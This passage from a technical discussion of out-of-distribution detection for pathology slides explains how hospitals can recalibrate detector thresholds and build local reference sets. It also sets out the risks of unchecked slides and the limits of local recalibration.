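A hospital can instead adapt the detector to its own slides. The simplest way is to change the threshold without changing the scores. In the example with the new scanner, raising the threshold until the detector accepted 95% of local familiar slides would bring it back to 495 false alarms and 75 true ones.

The hospital needs enough slides to set this threshold reliably. If it sets the threshold at the highest score among 20 familiar slides, the false-alarm rate will be just under 5% on average, but it could plausibly be as high as 17%. The earlier calculation showed that a hundred slides give a much steadier rate. The slides should come from many days and all the scanners in use, because a single batch might have an unusual stain.

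Some of those slides may contain unseen tissue that nobody has noticed. Suppose a hospital uses the same detector and sets the threshold to flag the highest-scoring 5% of all its slides, without checking their diagnoses. If 1% of the slides show unseen tissue, the detection rate falls only from 75% to about 73%. If 10% do, it falls to 44%, because the unusual slides push the threshold up. A specialist center would therefore need a pathologist to check the slides before it sets the threshold.

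Local slides can also serve as reference images for a distance score. This is a larger change than setting a new threshold, but unlike a new threshold, it can improve how the score ranks images. The gains from Kather-16 images in *SOoD* suggest that it can help considerably. A hospital that uses ZIO could choose its example slides from its own archive, although nobody has yet measured how much this reduces false alarms.

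Unchecked slides do more damage in a patch-level reference set than in the slides used to set a threshold. One node full of lymphoma can add thousands of patches to the reference set. If a nearest-neighbor score uses the ten closest patches, the matches for a later lymphoma may all come from that node, and the lymphoma may pass as familiar. Hospitals can reduce the risk by having pathologists confirm the reference slides and by counting only a few of a patch's neighbors from any one patient. They also need separate slides for setting the threshold, since a reference slide is its own closest match.

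A local threshold can't fix a score that ranks tissue poorly within that laboratory, whichever slides a hospital uses to set the threshold. In the table at the start of this section, the original threshold caught 80% of unseen tumors at the new laboratory, but only because it also flagged 44% of familiar slides. Raising it until only 5% of familiar slides are flagged would reduce detection of unseen tumors to 26%.
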